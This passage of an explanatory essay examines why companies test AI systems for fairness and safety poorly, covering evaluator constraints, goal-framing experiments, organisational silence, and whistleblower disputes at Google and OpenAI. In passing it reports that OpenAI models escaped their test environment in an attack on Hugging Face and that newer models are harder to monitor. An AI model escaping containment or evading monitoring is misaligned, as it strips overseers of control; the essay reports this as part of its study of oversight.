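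The new specialists still compete with product development for staff and time. Senior managers tend to direct hiring towards products, and they assign software engineers to building models before fairness testing. Designers and policy staff are especially scarce in responsible AI teams, and their jobs are often insecure. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* and found that fairness often came after model performance, deadlines and missing features.

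### How evaluators settle for less

*Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Burke and Fiesler, 2025) examines what specialists do when they cannot test a system as well as they would like. The researchers interviewed 21 fairness experts from companies and universities, mainly about recommender systems, the software that chooses which songs, posts or job adverts a user sees. The experts practised satisficing, economists' term for accepting a satisfactory result when the best one is out of reach. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), quotes the interviews at length.

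Evaluators save time by testing fewer groups. One interviewee's team had a standard list of 12 or 15 characteristics that might affect how a system treats someone, but could not check every feature against all of them. Checking 15 characteristics takes at least 15 comparisons, and there are 105 possible pairs. The pairs matter because a system can serve women and older people well on average while serving older women badly. Evaluators may know this and still test sex and age only separately, the kind of surface-level check that Deng and colleagues describe.

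Evaluators also struggle to involve the people a system might harm. One of Smith's interviewees pointed out that a team cannot test a model with 4,000 people from every country in the two weeks before it ships. Another's company would not ask users about unreleased features, even under confidentiality agreements, because it thought this too risky for its public image. Some teams invent users instead. One evaluator described test accounts for people such as a nurse in Bangladesh, but accepted that this was not the same as recruiting a real nurse.

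Several interviewees looked for the fairest version of a system that kept business performance above a limit, and set no minimum standard of fairness. Suppose that a social network shows posts in a minority language 20 per cent less often than comparable posts in the main language. Version B of its software would narrow this gap to 15 per cent but lower user activity by 0.3 per cent. Version C would narrow the gap to 2 per cent but lower activity by 2 per cent. If managers accept a fall in activity of at most 0.5 per cent, the evaluator has to choose version B. If they instead required a gap of no more than 5 per cent, the evaluator would choose version C. Whoever sets the limit therefore largely decides how fair the product will be, however good the evaluator's work is.

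These compromises have a reasonable defence. One interviewee observed that a company with no revenue will close, which also ends its fairness work. A narrow test can also reveal a serious fault that the company then repairs. Smith accepts this argument but acknowledges that simplified measures, invented users and waiting for complaints can all make harm worse. The compromise becomes dangerous when managers treat a check of two groups as proof that the system is fair.

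Evaluators need training as well as time. Deng and colleagues found shortages of expertise in more than 120 studies, even among people whose job was responsible AI. In one of those studies, by Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then defended the model with the measures they had picked.

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men complain to a retailer's chatbot, that 50 of the women and 30 of the men have good reason to, and that the chatbot gives vouchers to exactly those 80 customers. The chatbot is perfectly fair by a common measure called equal opportunity, which compares how often deserving members of each group receive a benefit. Another measure compares how often all members of each group receive the benefit, and it shows a gap of 20 percentage points. An evaluator has to decide which measure suits refunds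 and vouchers, because they would learn very little about the chatbot by running both and reporting the more flattering result.

### Who may delay a launch

Evaluators seldom control the products they test. One of Smith's interviewees said evaluators could do little without the support of the team that owned the model. The team might say it was interested but had no capacity this quarter, and ask the evaluator to "come back in three to six months". The interviewee considered this reasonable, but a team that launches every quarter will have released at least one more version by then. The resistance from leaders that Deng and colleagues describe is also likely to be strongest late in a project, when a delay costs most.

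Another of Smith's interviewees pointed to a conflict of interest, because product teams want to release quickly and a fairness audit can slow them down. Evaluators who are separate from the people who build the model can criticise the product more freely but have less influence over its design and timetable. To make up for this, a company would have to give them some formal power over the launch.

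Rakova and colleagues put the problem to 13 small groups at a machine learning conference. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to oversight committees and board members, a veto that nobody could overrule for other reasons. A veto would make evaluators harder to ignore, but the participants had not tested the idea. Their support is also unsurprising, because they had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI.

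Managers can fairly object that an evaluator who does not answer for sales may block a useful product over a minor fault, especially if the evaluator fears blame for any harm. A company could instead set a test's pass mark in advance and let the evaluator veto a launch only if the system fails. The evaluator could then stop a launch for a serious fault without having the final say on everything else.

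Some companies have set up review boards, and researchers have proposed modelling them on the committees that approve research on human subjects. Such boards could bring in outside experts and make clear who is responsible for a decision. Deng and colleagues found that these boards remain rare and often lack clear authority, money or a place in the development process. If a board can only give advice, the product team can ignore it and launch as planned.

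### When testing becomes paperwork

Staff can fail to use formal procedures properly. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing staff at a technology organisation that had a responsible AI (RAI) team, with templates, training and set procedures. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation when she filled in a template. Another team completed its assessment forms retrospectively, solely to show clients that it had complied. In project meetings, staff treated responsible AI as a minor risk compared with client deadlines.

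These observations are valuable because the researchers did not have to rely only on what employees remembered or wished to admit. But they come from one organisation, which did not allow recordings. The researchers also saw only meetings and working sessions, so staff may have discussed risks elsewhere.

This behaviour came partly from deadlines and partly from many employees' belief that responsible AI had nothing to do with their work. Nahar and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in the subject. Some read stories about severe and surprising harms that systems like their own might cause. In one, maintenance software delays repairs to a rarely used lift, and a disabled employee who depends on it is trapped. Participants who read these stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read more ordinary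 ones, and identified five times as many new categories of harm.

The experiment suggests that a bigger budget would not solve the whole problem, since an employee who sees no danger will not ask for time to test for it. It does not show how long the effect would last. Participants in a study do not have a client waiting for their results, and listing a harm is much easier than delaying a product to prevent it.

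Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, business, research and survivor-support organisations who were involved with AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. The participants often had genuine ethical commitments, but they narrowed or postponed some concerns because their professions and institutions had taught them to regard other matters as more important.

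Software that looks for signs of trafficking in escort adverts may rely on features that also appear in adverts for consensual sex work. An investigator may think mainly about the cases the software could find, while someone who supports survivors may worry more about the people it could wrongly expose to the police. If the investigator designs the evaluation, it may measure only how many trafficking cases the software detects and omit the people wrongly exposed, even without commercial pressure. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common such omissions are, but they make it less plausible that money and deadlines explain every weak evaluation.

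### Start-ups and organisations that use AI

Deng and colleagues found that start-ups had more trouble supporting responsible AI work than large technology companies did. Start-up staff often recognised the value of a bias assessment, but their companies were struggling to survive and had no specialist teams. A small company's product may be just as dangerous to each user as a large company's, but testing it can take a much larger share of revenue. A €30,000 test would take 3 per cent of annual revenue at a company that earns €1 million a year, and only 0.003 per cent at one that earns €1 billion.

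Most of the studies discussed so far concern organisations that build AI. An organisation that buys a finished system may have nobody qualified to test it, which is risky in a hospital. A model that predicts which patients will deteriorate may work well for patients like those in its training data, but less well in a hospital whose patients are older or sicker. Staff can find this out only by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to their own patients.

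They also need to test for bias separately from accuracy. If the model is right for 95 per cent of the 900 patients in one ethnic group and 60 per cent of the 100 patients in another, its overall accuracy is 91.5 per cent. A hospital that checks only this figure may be satisfied with a model that is wrong for 40 per cent of patients in the smaller group.

Fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their AI systems in use for accuracy, misuse and drift (a change in performance over time), according to 2025 figures from Gradient Flow cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026). Among small firms, the share was only 9 per cent. The gap is understandable, because monitoring, unlike a test before release, takes up someone's time for as long as the system runs.

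Williams and Scurrell also cite research by Dolin and colleagues, which found that only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator of medical devices, had a plan for surveillance after release. This does not show how many hospitals monitor the tools they use, because a hospital may monitor a tool without a plan from the developer or ignore a plan it has. Williams and Scurrell selected both figures to support their case for outside monitoring, and neither measures how well anyone monitors. Even so, the figures suggest that many deployers would be slow to notice a system that had begun to fail.

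### How common weak evaluation is

Interviews can give a badly distorted estimate of how often companies skip tests, because people choose whether to take part. Suppose 300 of 1,000 practitioners have seen their employer skip an important test. If 10 per cent of those 300 agree to an interview, but only 2 per cent of the other 700 do, the researcher will speak to 30 people who have seen a test skipped and 14 who have not. About 68 per cent of the interviewees will report a skipped test, although the true share is 30 per cent. Inviting 10,000 people would not reduce this error if the response rates stayed the same.

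Studies that rely on volunteers may also miss the companies that test least. Nahar and colleagues note that motivated practitioners are more likely to volunteer for studies of responsible AI tools. Employees who never think about the subject are therefore easy to miss, and a company with no responsible AI staff has no specialist to interview. Rakova and colleagues recruited some participants through recommendations from earlier ones, which helped them gain trust on a sensitive subject but probably led them to people with similar views.

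To get a reliable figure, a researcher would need to choose product launches at random and inspect the test records for each, which few companies would welcome. Surveys are a poor substitute because an executive who says the company tests for bias may mean a thorough audit or a few hours of checks.

The evidence is less independent than 161 separate studies might seem, because the research teams overlap. Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research co-wrote the review by Deng and colleagues, the checklist study and the interview study led by Holstein. Three of the checklist study's four authors worked at Microsoft Research. Researchers who work together may ask similar questions and notice similar problems.

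Microsoft sells AI products and developed Fairlearn, one of the software packages whose growing use Deng and colleagues count as progress. Loyalty to an employer is unlikely to explain their main finding, which reflects badly on the technology industry. Their account of improvement since 2023 deserves more caution, because a technology company would welcome that conclusion.

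## How goals framed as gains or as losses change managers' choices

Evaluators with bigger budgets and a right of veto could test more, but managers also have to want the tests. That depends partly on managers' goals, and a company can frame much the same goal as a gain or as a loss. For example, the retailer's sales director could tell the chatbot team to win new customers or to avoid losing existing ones. Psychologists have studied this difference mainly through experiments, few of which involve AI.

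Their work draws on regulatory focus theory, in which "regulatory" refers to how people regulate their own behaviour, not to law. *Beyond Pleasure and Pain* (Higgins, 1997), a psychology paper, distinguished two ways of pursuing a goal. People with a promotion focus want accomplishment and growth, so they are cheerful when they gain something and dejected when they miss a gain. People with a prevention focus want safety and try to meet their responsibilities, so they are calm when nothing goes wrong and agitated when they suffer a loss.

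Upbringing can give someone a lasting tendency towards one focus, but a situation can also bring on either focus temporarily. In one study that Higgins describes, students reported how their hopes or their duties had changed over time, and this affected which parts of a story they later remembered best. He also mentions a boss's feedback and task instructions as triggers, so employers can influence their staff's focus without meaning to.

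The theory predicts that each focus leads to different mistakes. An error of commission is doing something one should not have done, such as launching a chatbot with a serious fault. An error of omission is failing to do something worthwhile, such as holding back a chatbot that works well. In *Regulatory focus and strategic inclinations*, Crowe and Higgins (1997) ran two experiments in which they induced one focus or the other. When participants had to decide whether they had detected a signal, those with a prevention focus took longer and gave more cautious answers.

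Caution of this kind would help if a manager asked a tester whether a chatbot was safe enough to launch, but it might do harm if the manager asked whether the tester had found a serious fault. A false alarm is also an error of commission, so a cautious tester might not mention a vague suspicion. Crowe and Higgins did not study safety testers, but the example shows why a prevention focus need not always favour safety.

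### Four experiments on AI and company goals

Kirshner and Lawson (2025), in *Preventing promotion-focused goals*, applied the theory to AI in four experiments on when people would accept "unethical pro-organisational behaviour", which is wrongdoing intended to benefit an employer. Participants read about a company that could improve its AI system's performance at the expense of fairness or explainability, meaning how well people can understand the system's decisions. The experiments involved more than 400 people in total, according to *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation*, an account by UNSW Business School. Kirshner works at the university and Lawson studied there.

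The descriptions of the company differed by a few words about its goal. In one pair, a digital marketing and retail business was either "striving to be a leader and one of the largest firms" or "maintaining its position as a well-regarded firm". The first wording was meant to encourage a promotion focus, and the second a prevention focus.

In Study 1A, participants who read the promotion goal placed less value on fairness. For example, they thought it less important that the company's AI should be inclusive and avoid unfair discrimination. They were also more willing to accept the unethical choice. Study 1B found the same pattern for explainability. In both studies, the change in values statistically accounted for at least part of the link between the goal and the decision.

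That statistical link does not prove the values caused the decision. Participants might have chosen the profitable system because it suited the company's goal, then played down fairness to justify their choice. Study 2A addressed this problem by intervening directly in the suspected cause, people's commitment to fairness. If a growth goal works by weakening that commitment, it should have less effect when something else keeps the commitment strong. Kirshner and Lawson report that the results supported their explanation.

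In Study 2B, Kirshner and Lawson examined what happens after a compromise. When the company had a promotion goal, such as growth, an unethical decision led people to value responsible AI less, which could make the next compromise easier. They call this a feedback loop and explain it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs or aims. A manager whose goal is to minimise risk will feel uneasy after approving an unfair system and may respond by taking fairness more seriously. A manager whose goal is growth feels less conflict because the unfair system serves that goal.

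Suppose the retailer's manager wants the chatbot to offer vouchers to men and women at rates no more than 5 percentage points apart. In March the manager approves a profitable version with a 6-point gap, and comes to see that as normal. By June, a 7-point gap looks like a small concession. The experiments support each of these steps separately, but Kirshner and Lawson did not follow managers through a series of real launches. A customer's complaint in April might undo the effect before it built up.

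The size of the effects is also unclear, because neither the paper's abstract nor UNSW Business School's account gives effect sizes or the number of participants in each study. If Kirshner and Lawson divided 400 people evenly among the studies, each study had about 100, or 50 for each goal. A study of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is more than half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. Significant results from small studies often overstate the true effect, so rewording a strategy document may change a company's testing less than these results suggest.

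### Why a cautious goal is different from fear

Kirshner and Lawson recommend prevention goals for business units that design and develop AI. UNSW Business School's account goes further, describing prevention-focused organisations that were more likely to delay deployment, even under competitive pressure. But participants in the experiments responded to invented scenarios, and none lost a bonus or faced complaints from a sales director because of a delay.

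These results give even less support to the claim that fear of failure improves safety. The prevention wording described a company maintaining its position, which sounds secure, whereas an executive who expects to lose their job over a failed product is under threat. The wording also called the company "well-regarded", so participants may have been protecting its reputation. The reported results only compare the two goals with each other, so they don't show whether the prevention goal made people more careful or the growth goal made them less careful. If the growth goal explains most of the difference, a company could get much of the benefit by toning down its talk of market leadership, without making anyone afraid of failure.

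The effect of a prevention goal also depends on which loss people are trying to prevent. A sales director who fears losing customers to a rival has a prevention goal too, but it gives them a reason to launch early. Google may likewise have hurried its response to ChatGPT as much to defend its existing business as to grow.

People may also fear missing a target. *Fear of goal failure and unethical behavior* proposes that this fear wears down the mental resources people need to behave well, which leads them to make unethical choices. An evaluator afraid of missing a launch date might then cut corners in the tests.

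The link between prevention motivation and ordinary caution has better support. In *Motivational Affordance and Risk-Taking Across Decision Domains*, Zou and Scholer (2016) found that people with stronger prevention motivation took fewer risks in six areas of life, including health and safety, ethics and investment. Stronger promotion motivation was associated with more risk-taking only in social life and investment. This suggests that growth goals are most dangerous where a risk offers a real chance of gain, as an early product launch usually does. But people who avoid risks to their own health may still accept risks to strangers, and strangers often bear the risk when a company releases an AI system.

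No direct replication of Kirshner and Lawson's experiments appears to have been published, but a failed replication of a related finding gives some reason for caution. Earlier researchers had reported that people act more strongly on their moral tendencies when they pursue a goal in a way that suits their regulatory focus. In *Revisiting regulatory fit and its effect on honesty*, Ścigała, Schild and Pfattheicher (2025) did not find this effect in three studies with 3,150 participants. They had registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Kirshner and Lawson tested a different claim, which may still be right, but they also relied on a small change in people's motivation having a measurable effect on their ethics.

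### Persistence with a failing project

A manager may have to decide whether to cancel an AI system after the company has spent most of the budget. Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a project despite clear signs that it would be better to stop. A prevention focus, or concern with avoiding losses, could push the manager either way, because continuing a failing project risks further losses but cancelling it makes the existing loss final.

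Molden and Hui (2011) tested the effects of promotion and prevention focus in two experiments with 238 participants. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarises the results. People with a promotion focus were less likely to persist than those with a prevention focus or those in a control group. People with a prevention focus showed the usual tendency to persist when they were responsible for the original decision. A prevention focus therefore did not protect people from this mistake, though the summary does not suggest that it made the mistake worse.

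These results seem to conflict with those of Crowe and Higgins, who found that people with a prevention focus gave up more readily on a difficult task or after a failure. The results may differ because someone who abandons a hard puzzle avoids further failure and loses little, while a manager who cancels a product has to report that the money spent on it is lost.

In four studies, Scholer, Zou and colleagues (2010, *When risk-seeking becomes a tactical necessity*) found that people in a prevention focus took risks if they had already suffered a loss and could eliminate it only through the risky option. Suppose the retailer has spent €200,000 on its chatbot and can recover the money only by launching before Christmas. A manager who hates losses may then choose to launch with too little testing. If the retailer could recover the money by launching with refunds switched off, the same manager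 would have a safer option. OpenAI's plan to release an earlier, tested version of GPT-4o if the new one failed was a fallback of this kind.

Growth goals can also make people persist with a project. Barsky and Zyphur (2016), in *Disentangling sunk-costs and completion proximity*, studied how regulatory focus affects decisions about projects that are unlikely to succeed. Nickel and colleagues report that people with a promotion focus in these experiments were more likely to continue when a project was close to completion. Companies do much of their safety testing at that stage, so a promotion focus may be least helpful when the test results arrive.

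Nickel and colleagues ran their own experiments with managers who had recently helped decide on new products. In the first, 126 managers imagined that their company had spent €15.68 million on an airbag sensor. The sensor would cost another €3 million to launch and earn €250,000 a year, half the company's target. The company would need 12 years to earn back the launch cost alone, yet 47 per cent of the managers recommended launching it.

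Managers' willingness to fund the airbag sensor depended partly on an earlier failure. Half had read that they once recommended a brake sensor that failed after launch. The others had read that they once advised against a brake sensor and then saw a competitor succeed with a similar one. The second group was more willing to fund the airbag sensor by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale, which Nickel and colleagues describe as a small to moderate effect. This suggests that "fear of failure" can make a manager more or less willing to fund a new product, depending on whether the last failure was a bad launch or a missed opportunity.

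In the second experiment, 176 managers considered whether a company should sell its new adhesive technology for $1.8 million or continue with a project worth an estimated $1.17 million. Sixty-four per cent recommended continuing. Nickel and colleagues had measured each manager's regulatory focus with a questionnaire, and prevention focus had almost no direct relationship with persistence (a correlation of 0.009).

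Managers' prevention or promotion focus did, however, affect how they responded to an earlier failure. Among managers with a weak prevention focus, those who had launched a failed product expected more regret from continuing with the adhesive than those who had missed a success did, and this made them less likely to continue. Among managers with an average or strong prevention focus, the type of earlier failure did not significantly affect this expected regret. Managers with a very strong promotion focus expected more regret from dropping the adhesive if they had missed a success, which made them more likely to continue.

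These findings are less certain than those of the first experiment, because the managers' own choices determined which failure they experienced. Both products were failing commercially, and neither was dangerous. A manager might persist with an unprofitable adhesive but stop a chatbot that tells customers to charge a swollen battery. The experiments are better evidence of how managers act when a product misses its sales forecast, and those managers may cut testing to save money.

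### Refusing a useful system

Managers who fear failure may also avoid AI altogether. Tse and Karimov argue that many public bodies feel they must get a technology right the first time, because a disappointing result may look like incompetence or a misuse of public money. A bank may likewise reject software that checks customers' backgrounds, because a malfunction could force it to pay penalties and compensation. Rejecting a system prevents any harm it might cause, but the existing process's mistakes continue to harm people.

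Managers who refuse a system also lose the chance to learn whether their fear was justified. Tse and Karimov describe in-house scientists who cannot build a model with more than 60 per cent accuracy and so disbelieve a supplier that claims 85 per cent. They are right that suppliers exaggerate, but a trial on the organisation's own data could settle the question. A public body could run that trial without using the system to decide real cases.

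The evidence from Tse and Karimov's clients is anecdotal, but an experiment with business decision-makers supports part of their argument. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) gave randomly chosen participants arguments that bias in algorithms is inescapable. These participants were more likely to abandon AI in favour of human review, and they expected more lawsuits and bad publicity. The effects persisted even when the AI reduced differences between sexes and racial groups, and when engineers could feasibly have made it fairer.

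Suppose that human recruiters shortlist men 10 percentage points more often than equally qualified women, and that software would cut the gap to 4 points. A manager who rejects the software for fear of a discrimination scandal keeps the larger gap. The manager may still feel safer, since a biased algorithm could make headlines while the recruiters' habits attract little notice. Cowgill and colleagues' results show that managers can become more worried about AI without making better decisions about fairness. They do not show that expecting lawsuits caused the managers' decisions, because the arguments could have changed the expectations and the decisions separately.

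### What companies pay executives to do

Executive pay could provide a test outside the laboratory, because a bonus gives managers a real reason to pursue a goal. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* (2026), a review of about 2,500 public companies' filings for the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, found that only 58 included AI in executive incentives, about seven of them with an explicit AI measure. A later Pearl Meyer count found 65 companies, about nine with an explicit measure.

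Most of these companies reward executives for adopting AI, building up skills or transforming the business, which are promotion goals in Higgins's terms. One industrial company based about 5 per cent of its annual incentive on the adoption and use of AI, replacing a measure of environmental, social and governance performance. Ralph Lauren planned to replace its citizenship and sustainability measures with AI measures, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI as a Performance Metric*. For an executive with a target bonus of €400,000, a 5 per cent measure would determine €20,000, which is a small part of the total but gives the executive a personal reason to resent a delayed launch.

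A few companies reward caution. Haggerty mentions one that assesses an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI and managing its risks. But Haggerty counted incentives and did not measure their effect on testing. The review also covered only public companies, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. No published field study appears to have examined whether linking pay or targets to AI safety changes how thoroughly a company tests. A large company could run one by randomly assigning half its product teams to win market share and the other half to protect existing customers, then comparing how many serious faults each group found and repaired before launch.

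## Why employees keep safety concerns to themselves

Executives can act only on the faults that staff report, even if they are cautious and their bonuses reward caution. The person who first notices a fault usually works several levels below anyone who can delay a launch, and people at each level may have reasons to keep quiet.

In *Organizational Silence*, the paper that named this problem, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000) argued that employees withhold what they know because they come to share two beliefs, that speaking up changes nothing and that it is dangerous. Managers encourage both beliefs when they dislike criticism, assume they know best and treat disagreement as disloyalty. Such managers tend to make decisions alone and seldom ask for feedback, so their staff conclude that nobody wants to hear bad news.

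The paper offers a theory but no measurements. Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) later interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent recalled an important concern that they felt unable to raise with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. Ordinary embarrassment may therefore keep many people quiet without any threat of dismissal.

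*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior. The term refers to relations between colleagues, not to the safety of a product. Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety were more willing to discuss errors and ask for help. These habits were associated with better performance.

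In an earlier study of eight hospital units (1996), Edmondson expected well-led nursing teams to make fewer medication errors, but their records showed more, probably because the nurses hid fewer mistakes. A research assistant who did not know the error figures judged how openly each unit talked about mistakes, and the more open units tended to have more recorded errors. Eight units is a small sample, but the result suggests that counts of reported errors can mislead. If one team makes 10 errors and reports eight, while another makes 20 and reports four, the second team appears to make half as many errors as the first when it actually makes twice as many.

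### From a tester's doubt to an executive's decision

Suppose one of the retailer's testers sees the chatbot give a customer someone else's address. This happens twice in several hundred conversations, and the tester cannot reproduce it. If the engineers investigate and find nothing, they will have lost a day and the tester may look incompetent. The experts who thought OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o felt slightly off had a similar difficulty, because they could offer only an impression.

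If the tester speaks up, the team leader learns that the team may have introduced a serious fault and found it late. The leader may fear blame and ask for more proof before telling anyone else. The product manager then hears about "one privacy anomaly, not reproduced". The sales director receives a one-page summary that may not mention it.

A safety concern can fail to reach the director even if nobody lies. If the tester, the team leader and the product manager each have a 70 per cent chance of passing it on, it reaches the director only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). By then it also seems less serious than it did to the tester.

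Fear of blame can also lead employees to raise concerns. A product manager who expects an inquiry if the chatbot leaks addresses may email the director at once, so that the director shares the responsibility. A company can use this fear by requiring named people to sign off the test results.

Once a manager has rejected a concern, a tester who wants to pursue it must go over the manager's head or outside the company, which makes dismissal a more serious worry. Technology companies often pay employees partly in shares that they earn over several years, and a dismissed tester would lose the shares not yet earned. If those shares are worth €200,000 and the tester sees a 5 per cent chance of dismissal, the expected loss from complaining is €10,000, before any loss of salary. The benefit goes to customers, who will probably never learn that the tester complained.

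A warning may also reach executives and change nothing, as happened when the two OpenAI employees wrote to them before the attack on Hugging Face. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases in which a company's formal ethical oversight has little effect on its decisions. An ethics team that can only advise is one example. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using corporate documents, public statements and reports, which reveal disputes that became public better than concerns that nobody raised.

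### Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied AI ethics. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from their training text. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. According to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it.

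Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had reached reviewers a day before its deadline and ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient. Gebru asked for an explanation of the review and set conditions for staying. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment immediately, citing an email she had sent to colleagues, but Gebru said she had been fired.

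Both sides agree that Google stopped the paper and that Gebru objected. They disagree about whether Google was enforcing an ordinary standard or suppressing criticism of a technology it wanted to sell. An academic conference later accepted the paper, which suggests that it met a normal standard for publication. To tell whether Google reviewed it more strictly than other papers, an outsider would still need to know how the company treated papers that praised its products or arrived equally late.

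Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at the company. AIWI says the case contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit. AIWI examined six cases with named whistleblowers, including this one. In all six, the employee first raised concerns internally and later went outside the company, and some change at the company followed. These cases are weak evidence that speaking up usually leads to change, because a person who complained internally, got nowhere and gave up would not appear among famous cases.

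Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a recurring pattern at technology companies, in which executives lose interest in a safety team and cut its funding, some of its members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and announces that safety is everyone's responsibility. A worried engineer may then find it harder to know whom to tell.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

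Former employees can usually speak more freely than current ones, since they no longer have a job to lose. But in May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract that barred them from criticising the company and from revealing the contract itself. Anyone who did not sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity, the part of their stake in OpenAI that they had already earned.

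OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the events where they could sell their equity, so even those who kept it had reason to avoid annoying the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Because of the secrecy clause, the public could not tell whether former employees who stayed silent had no criticisms or had promised not to voice them.

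Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Soon afterwards, the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI* that Altman had promised a remedy but so far had only offered to help people who contacted him privately. OpenAI then told current and former staff that it would not cancel vested equity, whatever they had signed, and changed its documents. It also released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

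OpenAI's defence is that it never carried out the threat. That matters to whether anyone lost money, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the threat worked, because a company has no need to take equity from people who stay silent. No one outside OpenAI knows how many people would have spoken about safety without the agreement. Many probably had no complaint or would have kept quiet out of loyalty.

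In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter on a "right to warn" about advanced AI. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also wanted protection for people who go public after other routes have failed. They accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

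OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The letter described no specific incident at either company. A sceptic could take this as a sign that the signatories had nothing alarming to report, but a supporter could answer that they were asking for permission to disclose details.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager.

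The three dismissed researchers published a letter on 8 October denying wrongdoing and warning that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

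Each of the three gives a different account of what happened:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that "talking to METR was my job", and the letter says he believed he was following the company's policies and norms.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.
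- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing and why. The letter says that board members and executives supported this work, and that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

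OpenAI has not answered these accounts point by point. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. The company did not directly answer questions about which policies the three fired researchers had broken. The researchers deny leaking information to The Information, a technology news site, which had reported that OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor.

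The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, but he may still not have been allowed to share everything he shared. Wang does not dispute that she opened a message she should not have seen, only how serious that was. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its internal policies on the incident "in real time", so an employee could have broken a rule that was unclear or had only just taken effect. If so, OpenAI's description of its policies as clear would be the weakest part of its case.

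The public does not know what information OpenAI believes the three mishandled, who received it, or whether the company tolerated similar conduct by others. By 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review of either account. All three had posted on X in September about safety or the need to slow frontier AI development. That timing is consistent with retaliation, but safety researchers post about these subjects so often that almost any dismissal of one would follow such a post.

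The researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with outside auditors. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with such auditors and would announce details in the coming weeks (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026).

The effect on the remaining staff does not depend on who is right about the dismissals. An employee who cannot tell which act led to a colleague's dismissal may avoid anything that might have been the cause, including permitted conversations with evaluators. OpenAI could reduce this fear by explaining in general terms which rules were broken, without revealing the information involved. So far, the main evidence that staff have become more afraid comes from the three people it dismissed, who have an interest in the dispute.

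### Confidentiality and retaliation

OpenAI has good reasons to keep much of this work secret. A full account of how its models escaped their test environment could help someone repeat the attack. Details of a model's biological knowledge could help someone make a weapon, and a rival could copy a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Publishing an investigation into a hack could expose the hacked company's weaknesses. If employees could share whatever they thought the public should know, customers and partners would stop trusting OpenAI with their information.

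The same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety concern. If a new model design makes a system more capable but harder to monitor, competitors and outside safety researchers would both want to know how it works. An employee who discusses the design without the technical details may think this is harmless, while a manager may think that even the design's existence is secret.

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He says he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing sensitive material. thezvi also reports in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner had written a critical memo and refused to sign a staff letter calling for the board to resign, but warns that this is only one side of the story. OpenAI later said that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

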